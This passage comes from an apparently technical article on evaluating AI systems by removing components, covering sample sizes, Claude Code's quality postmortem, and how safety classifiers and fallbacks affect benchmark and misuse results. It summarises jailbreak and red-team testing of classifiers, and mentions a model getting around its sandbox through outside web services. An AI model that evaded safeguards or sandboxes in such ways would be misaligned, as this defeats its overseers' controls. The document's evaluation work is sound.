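The formulas so far treat every task as independent, but related tasks may fail together. If a search tool can't find a document, for example, the system may fail all ten questions about it. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for this by treating each group of related questions as the unit. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one.

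When planning a test, the evaluator can multiply the number of tasks by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1) × r,

where m is the average number of tasks in a group and r is the correlation, within a group, of the differences between the two versions. If the 780 search tasks come in groups of ten and r is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 and the test needs about 1,480 tasks.

Removal tests are especially prone to this problem, since a component often matters for one kind of task and hardly at all for the rest. Kotawala gives an extreme example from a comparison of two models on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. The models' scores differed by 6.6 points, and 432 questions appeared to be enough to establish that gap. But the gap came mostly from particular subjects, and allowing for that raised the number of questions needed to 13,621, more than the test contains.

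Safety tests often include many rewordings of the same harmful request. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) estimates uncertainty by resampling each question together with all its rewordings. It also cites Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. Evaluators can use existing software for this, such as *evalci* (2026), a Python library for paired and clustered comparisons that also corrects for multiple tests.

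### Many comparisons

The invented assistant has four components, and scoring each removal on five measures makes 20 comparisons. If none of the removals had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would be

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, which here gives 0.05/20, or 0.25%. Holm's method is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Evaluators who can accept a few false findings among many can use the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of findings that are false.

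Stricter thresholds require larger samples. Bonferroni's correction for 20 comparisons raises the number of pairs needed from 780 to about 1,480. An evaluator who applies the correction but keeps 780 pairs will detect the 3-point fall only about 41% of the time.

Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces the chance of wrongly concluding that a component matters, but makes it easier to overlook one that does. That second risk matters most when the evaluator hopes to justify removing a component, and for a safety classifier it is usually the worse mistake. A sensible compromise is to choose one or two decisive measures for each component before the test, correct for those, and treat surprises on the other measures as reasons for a new test on fresh tasks. Checking the results every day and stopping at the first significant one is also a form of multiple comparison and needs its own correction.

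### Harms too rare to appear

A well-protected system may give no harmful answers at all in a test. If the true harm rate is p and the requests are independent, the chance of seeing none in n requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

With no harmful answers to 500 requests, the harm rate could therefore still be 0.6%. Getting the bound down to 0.1% takes 3,000 requests.

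The invented assistant has a harm rate of 0.2% with both classifiers and 2% without the input classifier. In a test with 500 harmful requests, the full system would give one harmful answer on average, with a 37% chance of giving none. Without the input classifier, it would give about ten. The test is large enough to show that removing the classifier increases harm, but far too small to measure the full system's harm rate. If the true rates were a hundred times lower, both versions would probably give no harmful answers, and the test could not distinguish a classifier that prevents 90% of the harm from one that prevents none.

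Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence a clean result, meaning one with no harmful responses, provides. With 520 requests, the size of a widely used public set, a clean result is about 14 times as likely from a system with a 0.5% harm rate as from one with a 1% rate, but only 1.3 times as likely from a system with a 0.05% rate as from one with a 0.1% rate. The same test therefore gives good evidence about common harms but very little about rare ones. Better attacks can help more than extra requests. If an attack method succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe system and 10% against a safe one, a single failed attempt provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean ordinary requests do when comparing the 0.05% and 0.1% rates. The 90% and 10% success rates are illustrative, and an evaluator would first have to establish the rates for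 a real attack.

A reported harm rate of 0% means little unless the report also gives the number of requests. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that without the rounding rule, a reader can't tell whether the count was exactly zero. Four harmful answers to 1,000 requests round to 0% to the nearest percent. Repeated attempts at one task don't count as independent requests.

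### The Claude Code postmortem

In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained for weeks that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model.

The first change was deliberate. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen, so on March 4 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. Its tests had shown slightly worse results and much less delay on most tasks. Users disliked the trade-off, and the change was reversed on April 7. Anthropic had measured both success and delay but misjudged how users weighed them against each other.

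On March 26 Anthropic made a change meant to save users money by clearing Claude's old reasoning once if a session had been idle for more than an hour. That reasoning normally stays in the conversation as a record of why Claude made its earlier edits. Because of a bug, the software kept clearing it at every turn for the rest of the session, accidentally and silently removing a component of the system. Claude kept working but gradually lost the reasons for what it was doing, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools.

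The bug got through human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, so no number of tests on fresh sessions would have exposed it. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on April 10. Measuring cost might have exposed the bug sooner, because discarding the reasoning also stopped the software from reusing stored computation. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast.

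The third change came on April 16 with the new model Opus 4.7, which tended to be wordy. Anthropic added an instruction that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more. It had tested the instruction for several weeks and found no regression on its chosen evaluations. While investigating the complaints, it used a broader set of evaluations to test the effect of removing individual lines from the system prompt. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

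A 3% drop is about the size of the search-tool effect, which takes hundreds of paired tasks to detect even under favorable assumptions. The postmortem gives neither the number of tasks nor a margin of error, so the earlier tests may have been too small or covered the wrong kinds of task. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes the missed drop to the narrow choice of evaluations. The later finding could also be due to chance, since it was one bad result among many evaluations. The drop in both models makes that less likely, though results from two models on the same tasks aren't fully independent. Anthropic could easily withdraw a short instruction, so it didn't need to wait for proof.

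The three changes also affected different users at different times, so the overall decline looked like normal variation in feedback. A fault that lowers success by 30 percentage points in 5% of sessions lowers the average by only 1.5 points. An evaluator who tests long, interrupted sessions separately could find such a fault with a few dozen tasks.

### Reading a null result

A result of "no significant difference" may mean that the component has little effect or that the test was too small to detect one. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which compares ways of correcting bias in AI graders, tells readers to interpret its non-significant results as "no evidence of effect at n=400" rather than "no effect". The confidence interval is more informative. Suppose an assistant scores the same with and without its search tool on 780 paired tasks, but the two versions get different results on 9% of them.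 The 95% interval for the difference in scores runs from −2.1 to +2.1 percentage points, so the evaluator can rule out a 3-point fall but not a 1-point fall.

To show that a removal is harmless, the evaluator has to decide in advance how large a loss would be acceptable and then show that the true loss is smaller. If the limit is 1 point and the removal really has no effect, a test with an 80% chance of showing this needs about 5,600 pairs:

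n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 0.09 / 0.01² ≈ 5,600.

The value 1.645 replaces 1.96 because this test only needs to rule out a loss, not a gain. Showing that a component can be removed takes about seven times as many tasks as detecting the 3-point fall.

A null result is also more convincing if the same test can detect a known fault. Kaplan used such positive controls in a 2026 study of how more efficient ways of running a model affect its answers, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. Both works also compare two samples from the same model, where any difference must be noise. For the search tool, an evaluator could make a tenth of the searches return wrong results and check that the score falls. If it doesn't, the tasks probably don't depend on search, and a null result from removing the tool isn't evidence about users whose tasks do depend on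 it.

Even a precise null result applies only to the conditions tested. Anthropic's tests of fresh sessions gave no evidence about idle ones, nor did Qu and Chen's test in a rising market give any about a crash. Those conditions include the system's other components, so a developer who removes parts of agent software one at a time can fail to notice parts that compensate for each other's absence, as the assistant's two classifiers do.

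## Measuring the effect of removing a safety classifier

A safety classifier flags some harmless requests too, so removing it should raise the harm rate but also improve performance on ordinary tasks.

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model both with added classifiers (Claude Fable 5) and without them (Claude Mythos 5). The accompanying technical document, *System Card* (2026), gives scores for both on several tests, and these are the best public figures on ordinary tasks. Anthropic tested Mythos with its safeguards off, so the difference between the two scores on each test shows the effect of removing Fable's classifiers.

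### What happens to a flagged request

Fable's safeguards also cover work on building frontier AI models. The safeguard for this work originally altered the model's own capabilities while it ran. By June 11 Anthropic had replaced it with one that sends the request to an Opus model, so a test run on launch day had a different baseline from one run later that week.

How a flagged request is handled depends on where the user sends it. In Anthropic's web, desktop and mobile apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answers automatically and the app notifies the user. The Messages API, which developers use to connect their own software, returns a refusal with a machine-readable reason by default. Developers can retry the request themselves or turn on automatic fallback. In some other interfaces, the fallback is always on and the software records a session event each time.

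An evaluator who uses the API with default settings is therefore testing a different system from the one app users have. The evaluation tool Inspect lets the evaluator choose up to three fallback models, which it tries in order. UK AISI notes that if all of them decline, the result is a refusal. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in The Batch, when a request was flagged, Claude Code recorded the switch to Opus in a separate log and not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work.

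### The cost on ordinary tasks

Anthropic's summary table gives scores for both configurations on four tests. The last column below shows the share of tasks that would have to go to Opus 4.8 to explain the drop in score, if Opus did as well on those tasks as on the whole test.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Drop (points) | Share that would have to go to Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
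| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3% | 80% | 69.2% | 0.3 | 3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5% | 95% | 88.6% | 0.5 | 7% |
| OSWorld-Verified | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% | 0 | 0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% | 3.7 | 70% |

The two SWE-bench tests measure how well a model fixes real software problems, and OSWorld measures how well it uses a computer's graphical interface. The classifiers lower scores on these three tests slightly or not at all. The SWE-bench drops may only reflect rounding, because Anthropic reports Fable's scores on those tests as whole numbers.

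The tests that the classifiers affect most are the most likely to be missing from the table, so these pairs are not a random sample of Fable's work. For example, Anthropic published no separate Fable score for ProgramBench, in which a model rebuilds a program from its compiled form, because the cybersecurity classifiers block that category of task.

Terminal-Bench 2.1 is the exception, and it is also the only one of the four for which Anthropic states how often the fallback occurred. It has 89 coding tasks that an agent carries out on a command line. Anthropic ran each task five times per model, which makes 445 trials. In 20.9% of Fable's trials a classifier intervened and Opus 4.8 did the rest of the task. A simple mixture of the two models' scores predicts

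0.791 × 88.0% + 0.209 × 82.7% ≈ 86.9%.

Fable actually scored 84.3%, which is 2.6 points lower, or about 12 trials.

### Explaining the missing 2.6 points

In the trials without a fallback, Fable and Mythos are the same model. Apart from chance, the whole drop must come from the flagged trials:

drop = share flagged × (Mythos's score on the flagged trials − Fable's score on them).

The drop was 3.7 points and the flagged share was 0.209, so Fable must have scored about 17.7 points (3.7 / 0.209) lower on the flagged trials than Mythos would have. Over the whole test, Mythos leads Opus by only 5.3 points.

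Harder flagged tasks could explain the gap only if Opus fell especially far behind Mythos on them, because difficulty that lowers both models' scores equally cancels out of the formula. That is plausible for tasks that resemble security work, since Mythos is far better than Opus at some kinds of it. To account for the entire gap, Opus would have to trail Mythos by 17.7 points on the flagged tasks and by only 2 points on the others. Anthropic also ran Opus alone on all 89 tasks, so it could check this by looking up Opus's results on the tasks the classifiers flagged.

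Taking over a half-finished task may also lower Opus's score. If Opus is no further behind on the flagged tasks than elsewhere, the handover would have to lower its score by a further 12.4 points, making it fail about one in seven of the tasks it would otherwise have solved. Blocks often come late. LatchBio, which tests models on biological data analysis, found that on most of its benchmarks the majority of Fable 5.1's refusals came after the analysis had begun. In the median case, the model had already written about 1,900 tokens and run four commands. But a late handover could also help, because Opus inherits work that a stronger model started.

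Chance could also explain the 2.6 points. If two runs of the same system disagree on 12.3% of tasks, as they did in tests of the agent software Qwen Code, the 95% interval for the gap between prediction and result is about −0.4 to 5.6 points, which includes zero. The evidence for the 3.7-point drop from Mythos to Fable is slightly stronger, because its interval of roughly 0.4 to 7.0 points just excludes zero. Anthropic also shows that such scores can easily change. Harbor, which maintains the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, got 81% for GPT-5.5, while Anthropic got 83% with the same agent software and effort setting.

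A later test suggests that chance does not fully explain the result. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the next version, released in September, scored 85.02% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with fallback and 79.03% when every run that used a fallback counted as a failure. Fallbacks occurred in 23 of 267 runs. The two scores correspond to 227 and 211 successes, so runs with a fallback succeeded 16 times out of 23 (70%), while the others succeeded 211 times out of 244 (86%). The figures above also imply a 70% success rate on flagged trials for Fable 5, but the close match is partly luck, because 23 runs leave an uncertainty of about 20 points either way.

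The Vals AI result still doesn't separate hard tasks from handovers that hurt performance. An evaluator could separate them by running the flagged tasks with Mythos alone, with Opus alone, and with Opus taking over at the point where the classifier intervened. The difference between the first two runs is the performance lost by using a weaker model, and the difference between the last two is the performance lost by switching.

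The average loss is small for most users. Fewer than 5% of sessions involve a fallback, so even if success were 17.7 points lower in those sessions, average success would fall by less than 0.9 points. The loss is concentrated among people whose work resembles what the classifiers detect, such as security engineers, who might see a fallback every day.

### Counting the blocked tasks

With the API's default settings, a blocked task produces no answer, and the evaluator has to decide how to score it, which can change the result substantially. Vals AI, a company that runs independent benchmarks, found a high rate of refusals on biology and cybersecurity questions, so it ran Claude Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as the fallback (*Claude Fable 5*, 2026). Scored that way, Fable got 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and ranked second. When Vals AI counted the refusals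 as failures, Fable got 55.56% and ranked 94th (*Claude's Benchmark Problems*).

Mythos 5 scored 94.1% on the same questions in Anthropic's own test. Removing the classifiers appears to gain about 1 point if a fallback is in place and about 38 points if it isn't. The 1-point figure is rough because Anthropic and Vals AI ran the test separately, but differences in set-up are far too small to explain the contrast between the two gains. Fable's 55.56% mostly reflects how many questions the classifiers flagged, which must have been at least 37.6%, rather than its knowledge of science.

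Counting refusals as failures barely changes a broad average. It lowered Vals AI's overall index, which mostly covers subjects such as law, finance and coding, only from 75.14% to 74.92%. The index alone would therefore make the scoring rule seem unimportant.

Evaluators can also leave the refused tasks out. The software company Tessl compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 on 917 everyday tasks for coding agents, on which Fable led by 92.9 to 92.0. It had excluded 26 tasks that Fable refused and Opus finished. Suppose Opus did as well on those 26 as on the rest. Counting Fable's refusals as zero then gives it

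92.9 × 917 / 943 ≈ 90.3,

which puts it behind Opus. With a fallback to Opus, Fable would stay at about 92.9. Its narrow lead therefore exists for a customer who turns the fallback on and disappears for one who doesn't.

The right rule depends on the purpose. An evaluator who wants to know what app users receive should count the fallback's answers. Counting refusals as failures measures what a developer gets with the fallback off. Leaving out the blocked tasks shows how well the model does on tasks the classifiers allow, but it hides any performance lost to blocking, so it can't serve as the result of a removal test. It is safest to publish the number of blocked tasks and the success rate on them, so that readers can calculate all three scores.

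The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) counted fallback answers in its scores and reported that Fable used a fallback for about 8% of tasks in the firm's Intelligence Index, mostly science questions. Anthropic's figure is lower, at under 5% of sessions, but the two don't conflict because benchmarks contain a larger share of difficult science questions than ordinary use does.

The most extreme case is SRE Bench, which tests site reliability engineering (the work of keeping online services running). Vals AI recorded fallbacks for Fable 5.1 in 195 of 262 tasks, so other models finished three quarters of the tasks. The score was 22.90% with those tasks counted normally and 10.69% with them counted as failures. This means that 32 of the 195 tasks with a fallback succeeded (16%), compared with 28 of the other 67 (42%). The 22.90% is therefore not a score for Fable 5.1 alone, since more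 than half of the successes came from tasks that other models finished.

### Shares that do not add up

Published fallback figures need checking before anyone uses them in a calculation. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) introduces a test of more than 1,000 long professional tasks in 55 fields. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* states that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, and gives pass rates of 22.8% for the tasks Fable completed alone, 17.6% for those diverted to Opus 4.8 and 22.0% overall. If all the refused tasks were diverted, the overall rate should be about 21.0%.

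These numbers don't fit. If 35% of tasks went to Opus, the combined rate would be

0.65 × 22.8% + 0.35 × 17.6% ≈ 21.0%.

A combined rate of 22.0% requires a diverted share of about 15%, or between 13% and 18% allowing for rounding. Perhaps the 35% includes flagged tasks that the combined score leaves out, or comes from a different set of tasks. Until the figures are reconciled, the 35% shouldn't be used as a weight.

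GPT-5.5, which has no such fallback, had a pass rate of 23.8% in the comparison with Fable's unassisted tasks and 24.0% in the comparison with all tasks. If the first figure covers only the tasks that Fable completed alone, the diverted tasks were no harder for GPT-5.5 than the others, so task difficulty would be a poor explanation for the lower pass rate after a fallback on this test. The simpler explanation is that Opus 4.8 is a weaker model, with a pass rate of 15.8% when working alone.

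### Changes after the launch

Anthropic added a classifier before Fable 5 returned on July 1, which let evaluators test the effect of adding a classifier instead of removing one. The classifier targets a technique that Amazon researchers had reported. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

The evaluation company Mercor had tested Fable in June and repeated its tests afterwards. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports a fall of roughly 10 points, to 54.8%, on its software engineering test. Nearly all the loss came from tasks in which the model has to diagnose a fault from a running system's records. Scores on those tasks fell from 69.67% to 50.33%, while scores on tasks that connect pieces of software fell only from 61.33% to 59.33%. On a separate test of professional services work,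 the score hardly changed, from 43.6% to 43.3%. This second test serves as a control, because a worse model or a change in Mercor's set-up would probably have lowered that score too.

The fall is again too large to be explained by a simple mixture of Fable's and Opus's scores. Opus 4.8 scores 45.3% on the software test, about 20 points below Fable's June result, so a 10-point drop would require half of all tasks to have moved to Opus. It is more likely that the new classifier picks out tasks on which Opus does much worse than Fable, or that Opus does badly when it takes over halfway through a diagnosis.

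Blocking the reported technique may have prevented little harm. According to Anthropic, several less capable models could find the same software flaws, and every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. If that is right, the classifier blocked little help that attackers couldn't get elsewhere, while considerably hindering people who debug software. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the bypass, but others can easily test its claim.

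Later changes mostly reduced how often the safeguards intervened. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced in August that a retrained classifier had cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. By then, the fallback model for biology was the newer Opus 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session with Fable 5.1, released in September.

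Fewer fallbacks alone don't show that a classifier has improved, because an operator can always reduce them by raising the threshold, which also lets more harmful requests through. A fair comparison of two classifiers needs both the fallback rate and the rate at which each classifier triggers on harmful requests. Anthropic states that it verified that the new biology classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research requests, but it gives no rate for this alongside the 85% figure.

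For the November release, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* compares Fable and Mythos again on at least one test. It lists 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 on Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, which tests agents on scientific research. The 0.7-point difference is well within the noise of most agent tests. It also can't be compared directly with June's 3.7-point difference, because the tasks, the model, the classifiers and the fallback models have all changed.

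### The effect on harmful requests

Fable's classifiers had no measurable effect on a standard safety test. Anthropic sent a fixed set of harmful prompts, covering 16 policy areas in seven languages, to Fable and to Mythos, the configuration without the classifiers. Fable gave a harmless response to 96.94% of the prompts and Mythos to 97.09%, a difference smaller than the margins of error.

The result is correct but has little to do with the classifiers' purpose. Most of the 16 policy areas, which include child safety and election integrity, are outside the subjects the classifiers cover. The prompts were also direct requests, which the model usually declines even without the classifiers. Anthropic's standard instructions for its app made more difference in this test than the classifiers, raising Fable's share of harmless responses to 98.51%.

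The matching test of harmless prompts likewise doesn't measure how often the classifiers divert prompts to Opus. Fable refused 0.01% of the prompts and Mythos 0.03%, but an answer from Opus doesn't count as a refusal. Even a classifier that diverted every prompt could have had a refusal rate of zero.

Results are very different on tests of the subject the classifiers cover. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 on several cybersecurity tasks. If the classifiers sent every such task to Opus 4.8 from the start, the difference between the two models' scores would be the effect of removing the classifiers.

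| Cybersecurity test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147: trials with a full working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% | 79.6 |
| ExploitBench: average share of goals reached | 78% | 40% | 38 |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with a more serious flaw exploited | 32.4% | 18.2% | 14.2 |
| CyberGym: known flaws reproduced | 83.8% | 78.1% | 5.7 |

The differences range from enormous to slight, although the classifiers are the same throughout. A fallback model protects only against abilities it lacks. Opus can do most CyberGym tasks, so sending them to Opus would prevent very little.

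Anthropic did not publish Fable's scores on these tests. It reasons that the classifiers flag them so consistently that Fable must perform almost exactly like Opus 4.8. The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, which supports the claim of consistency. But the flag came after 27 turns on average, and Opus would continue from whatever Fable, the stronger model, had already achieved. Running Fable with the fallback on would show whether that earlier work changes the scores. When the classifiers blocked requests with no fallback, Anthropic found that Fable made no progress on its cybersecurity tests, though nobody was trying to evade the classifiers.

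Anthropic built an automated attacker from a version of Opus 4.7 without the usual refusals to test what happens when someone tries to get past the safeguards. The attacker had up to 400 turns per task and could go back and start again whenever a classifier blocked it. It got Fable to complete 5% of a set of short offensive tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7, each with its default safeguards.

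Measuring the classifiers' leave-one-out effect requires comparing Fable with Mythos 5 under the same attack, but Anthropic does not report a result for Mythos. The 52-point gap between Fable (5%) and Opus 4.8 (57%) is not a substitute, because they are different models. Mythos would probably complete more than 57% of the tasks, since it is more capable than Opus 4.8 and has no cybersecurity classifiers to get past, and the effect would then be larger than 52 points. However, Mythos might also decline more often on its own.

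Anthropic's audits of wider misuse also lack a proper removal test. In about 440 investigations per model, an AI investigator tried to draw Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 into misuse, with each model behind the classifiers in use at the time. Fable was the least susceptible, and its requests fell back to Opus in more than half of the conversations. Anthropic also audited Mythos without safeguards, but with more investigators, a broader set of instructions and no 50-action limit on the investigator. Repeating the smaller audit on Mythos without safeguards would have provided the missing test.

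### The Constitutional Classifiers experiments

An older paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), directly compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without an input and an output classifier. The researchers had trained both classifiers on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of what is allowed and what isn't. They tested the model on 10,000 machine-generated prompts designed to get around its safeguards. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them.

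Removing both classifiers therefore raised the success rate by about 82 points, whereas removing Fable's made no measurable difference on the fixed set of direct requests. The results differ mainly because the prompts differ. A model that declines nearly every direct request may still comply with most disguised ones, and a classifier is needed for those.

The 2025 classifiers raised refusals on real user traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in the sample of 5,000 conversations. Running the model with them took 23.7% more compute, which would be a lot for protection that most users never need.

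The 2025 results come from two versions of the system, so combining the early prototype's robustness with the later version's low refusal rate would be misleading. Human testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking the prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards on nearly all harmful questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be usable. The 0.38-point refusal figure comes from the later version, and a participant found a universal jailbreak for that version when Anthropic opened it to public attack in February 2025.

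*Constitutional Classifiers++*, by Cunningham and colleagues (2026), aimed to reduce the compute that classifiers need. Their final two-stage system used one-fortieth as much compute as a single exchange classifier and refused 0.05% of production traffic. The researchers supported their claims of robustness with 1,700 hours of attacks by human testers. The paper mainly compares classifier designs, so it is better evidence about which classifier to choose than about what happens without one.

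Fable's cybersecurity classifiers follow the same two-stage design, yet they intervened far more often. One reason is that sessions contain many requests, so 5% of sessions may be a much smaller share of requests. The larger reason is that Fable's classifiers covered more kinds of requests. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow selection of requests about biological weapons, but at launch Fable's classifiers diverted most requests about biology and chemistry. How much a classifier disrupts use depends at least as much on which requests the operator chooses to restrict as on how the classifier works.

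Anthropic deliberately set Fable's classifiers to block some probably harmless requests, a band it calls a safety margin, in order to catch more of the harmful ones. The number of blocked requests therefore greatly overstates the harm prevented. The number of successful bypasses is also misleading, because many of them only reach requests inside the margin. Anthropic and its partners have proposed grading each bypass by how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. A removal test can use the same grades to distinguish answers with real consequences from trivial ones.

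### Misusers who adapt

A person who wants a harmful answer doesn't stop after one refusal. The invented assistant shows how much difference this makes. Its harm rate per request is 0.2% with all components and 2% without the input classifier. Suppose a misuser can try several times and each attempt has the same independent chance of success. The chance of at least one harmful answer in k attempts is

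1 − (1 − p)ᵏ,

where p is the harm rate per request.

| Attempts | Full system | Without the input classifier | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 1.8 |
| 10 | 2.0% | 18.3% | 16.3 |
| 100 | 18.1% | 86.7% | 68.6 |
| 1,000 | 86.5% | nearly 100% | 13.5 |

In a test that sends each harmful prompt once, removing the classifier makes a difference of 1.8 points. When a misuser tries 100 times, removing it makes a difference of almost 69 points, so the single-attempt test understates how much the system depends on the classifier. With 1,000 attempts the difference shrinks again, because the misuser usually succeeds even with the classifier in place.

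Real misusers also learn from each refusal, so their attempts aren't independent and their chances of success improve over time. A fixed set of prompts can't capture this learning. It may also overstate how well the classifier works, since developers train classifiers on known attacks and public attacks soon become known to them. One of the outside organizations that tested Fable found that it complied with none of the harmful single requests about cybersecurity, with or without any of 30 published jailbreaks. But Anthropic reports that testers at UK AISI, who could adapt their methods, needed only a few hours to get answers to single offensive questions. After about two more days, they had extended their method to some multi-step tasks, though they couldn't yet complete long ones reliably.

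The safeguards held up better in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays people for successful bypasses. About 100,000 attempts in the public competition, or roughly 1,000 hours of work, produced no universal jailbreak and only two successes on individual tasks. Participants attacked Opus 4.8, which had safeguards similar to Fable's. They had no API access, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and could not rewind a conversation after a block. About 2,000 submissions against Fable itself produced no successes. The restrictions matter because a determined attacker would use rewinding and automation, and the automated attacker that had both succeeded on 5% of its tasks.

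Enough effort may defeat any classifier, so a removal test for safety should measure how harm changes with the attackers' effort rather than give a single rate. The evaluator gives the same attackers equal time against the system with and without the classifier, and records how many tasks they have completed after an hour, a day and a week. Anthropic expects Fable's cybersecurity classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, so it mainly claims that they delay attackers. That delay is much less useful if nobody monitors the system to detect the attacker and repair the weakness.

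The attackers also need to develop new attacks for each version of the system. An attack developed against the full system may be needlessly elaborate once the classifier is gone, and replaying it would underestimate what an attacker could do with a simpler one. Replaying old attacks after an operator adds a classifier would overestimate how much the classifier helps. Anthropic reported a success rate of over 99% for its July classifier, but that figure applies to the technique in Amazon's report, and people who know that the technique no longer works will try something else.

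## Measuring the effect of removing tools and instructions

When a tool is missing, an agent may get the same information another way, answer from memory, invent a result or stop. A success score measures how many tasks the agent still succeeds at, but not how it responded to the missing tool.

### The procedure for tools

The evaluator removes the agent's access to the tool, along with the instructions for using it. The model, its settings and its limits on tokens, steps and time stay the same, and both versions attempt the same tasks. In the tests by Gao and colleagues, the general-purpose agent OpenHands had 30 steps per task and the literature agent PaperQA2 had 500 seconds. Under such a limit, an agent may fail only because its workaround for the missing tool takes too long. Counting that failure makes the result misleading unless the deployed system has the same limit.

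The evaluator then reads the transcripts of tasks on which the full system used the tool. Without its search tool, the hypothetical assistant fails 23% of ordinary tasks. In those failures, it could admit that it can't check the answer, or it could make one up. Accuracy is 77% either way, but an assistant that makes up answers is much worse to rely on. The evaluator also checks answers given from memory, because they may be right about an old public fact but wrong about a security flaw from last week.

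OpenHands often switched to other tools when one was removed. Without web search, it used its browser and a page-fetching tool more. Without the browser, it searched more. When Gao and colleagues disabled all three web tools, its use of the command-line terminal rose substantially. If removing search has only a small effect, the agent may therefore still need the web and be reaching it in other ways.

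Sometimes the software, rather than the model, compensates for a removed component. PaperQA2 has one tool that finds papers and another that extracts evidence from them. In one run without the evidence tool, the agent kept searching for papers and collected no evidence. When its budget ran out, the software's routine for forcing an answer gathered the evidence automatically, and the agent then answered. The final score would not have shown that the software had gathered the evidence.

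### Published scores with and without tools

Developers often publish two scores for the same model, one with tools and one without. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, is a common choice. R&D World (2026) collected the developers' figures in June:

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 |
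| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 |

With 2,500 questions, the margin of error on each gain is under 3 points, so chance doesn't explain any of them. The gains are modest partly because the test's designers chose questions that a quick internet search can't answer.

According to *Humanity's Last Exam*, an online summary of the test, Mythos Preview's run with tools also had context compaction, which condenses earlier work to make room for more, and could use up to 3 million tokens. Some of the 7.9 points may therefore come from working longer rather than from the tools. Anthropic made a better-controlled comparison for Claude Fable 5.1 in September, with a cap of 1 million tokens and no compaction in both settings.

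Even there, the search tool differed from the one a customer would have. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the test, had another model check the transcripts for copied answers, and marked confirmed cases as wrong. It also limited the page-fetching tool to addresses that had already appeared in the conversation, because it had found that a model with unrestricted fetching could get around its sandbox by running code through outside web services. These precautions make the score more accurate, but an operator whose agent searches the open web can't assume the same gain.

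Fable's classifiers send some questions to a different model, which also makes the effect of tools harder to measure. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports an outside test in which Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions and scored 53%, including answers from Opus 4.8. If search results change how often the classifiers intervene, the measured effect of the tools will include that change.

Subtracting scores from different leaderboards is riskier still. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* notes that the official leaderboard focuses on models without tools, and that other lists mix scores from the full test with scores from its text-only part. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro first in October with 70.0%, a figure from the model's developer, but does not record the agent software or the evaluator. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now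 lists Humanity's Last Exam as a legacy evaluation and uses a version called HLE-Diamond in its main index.

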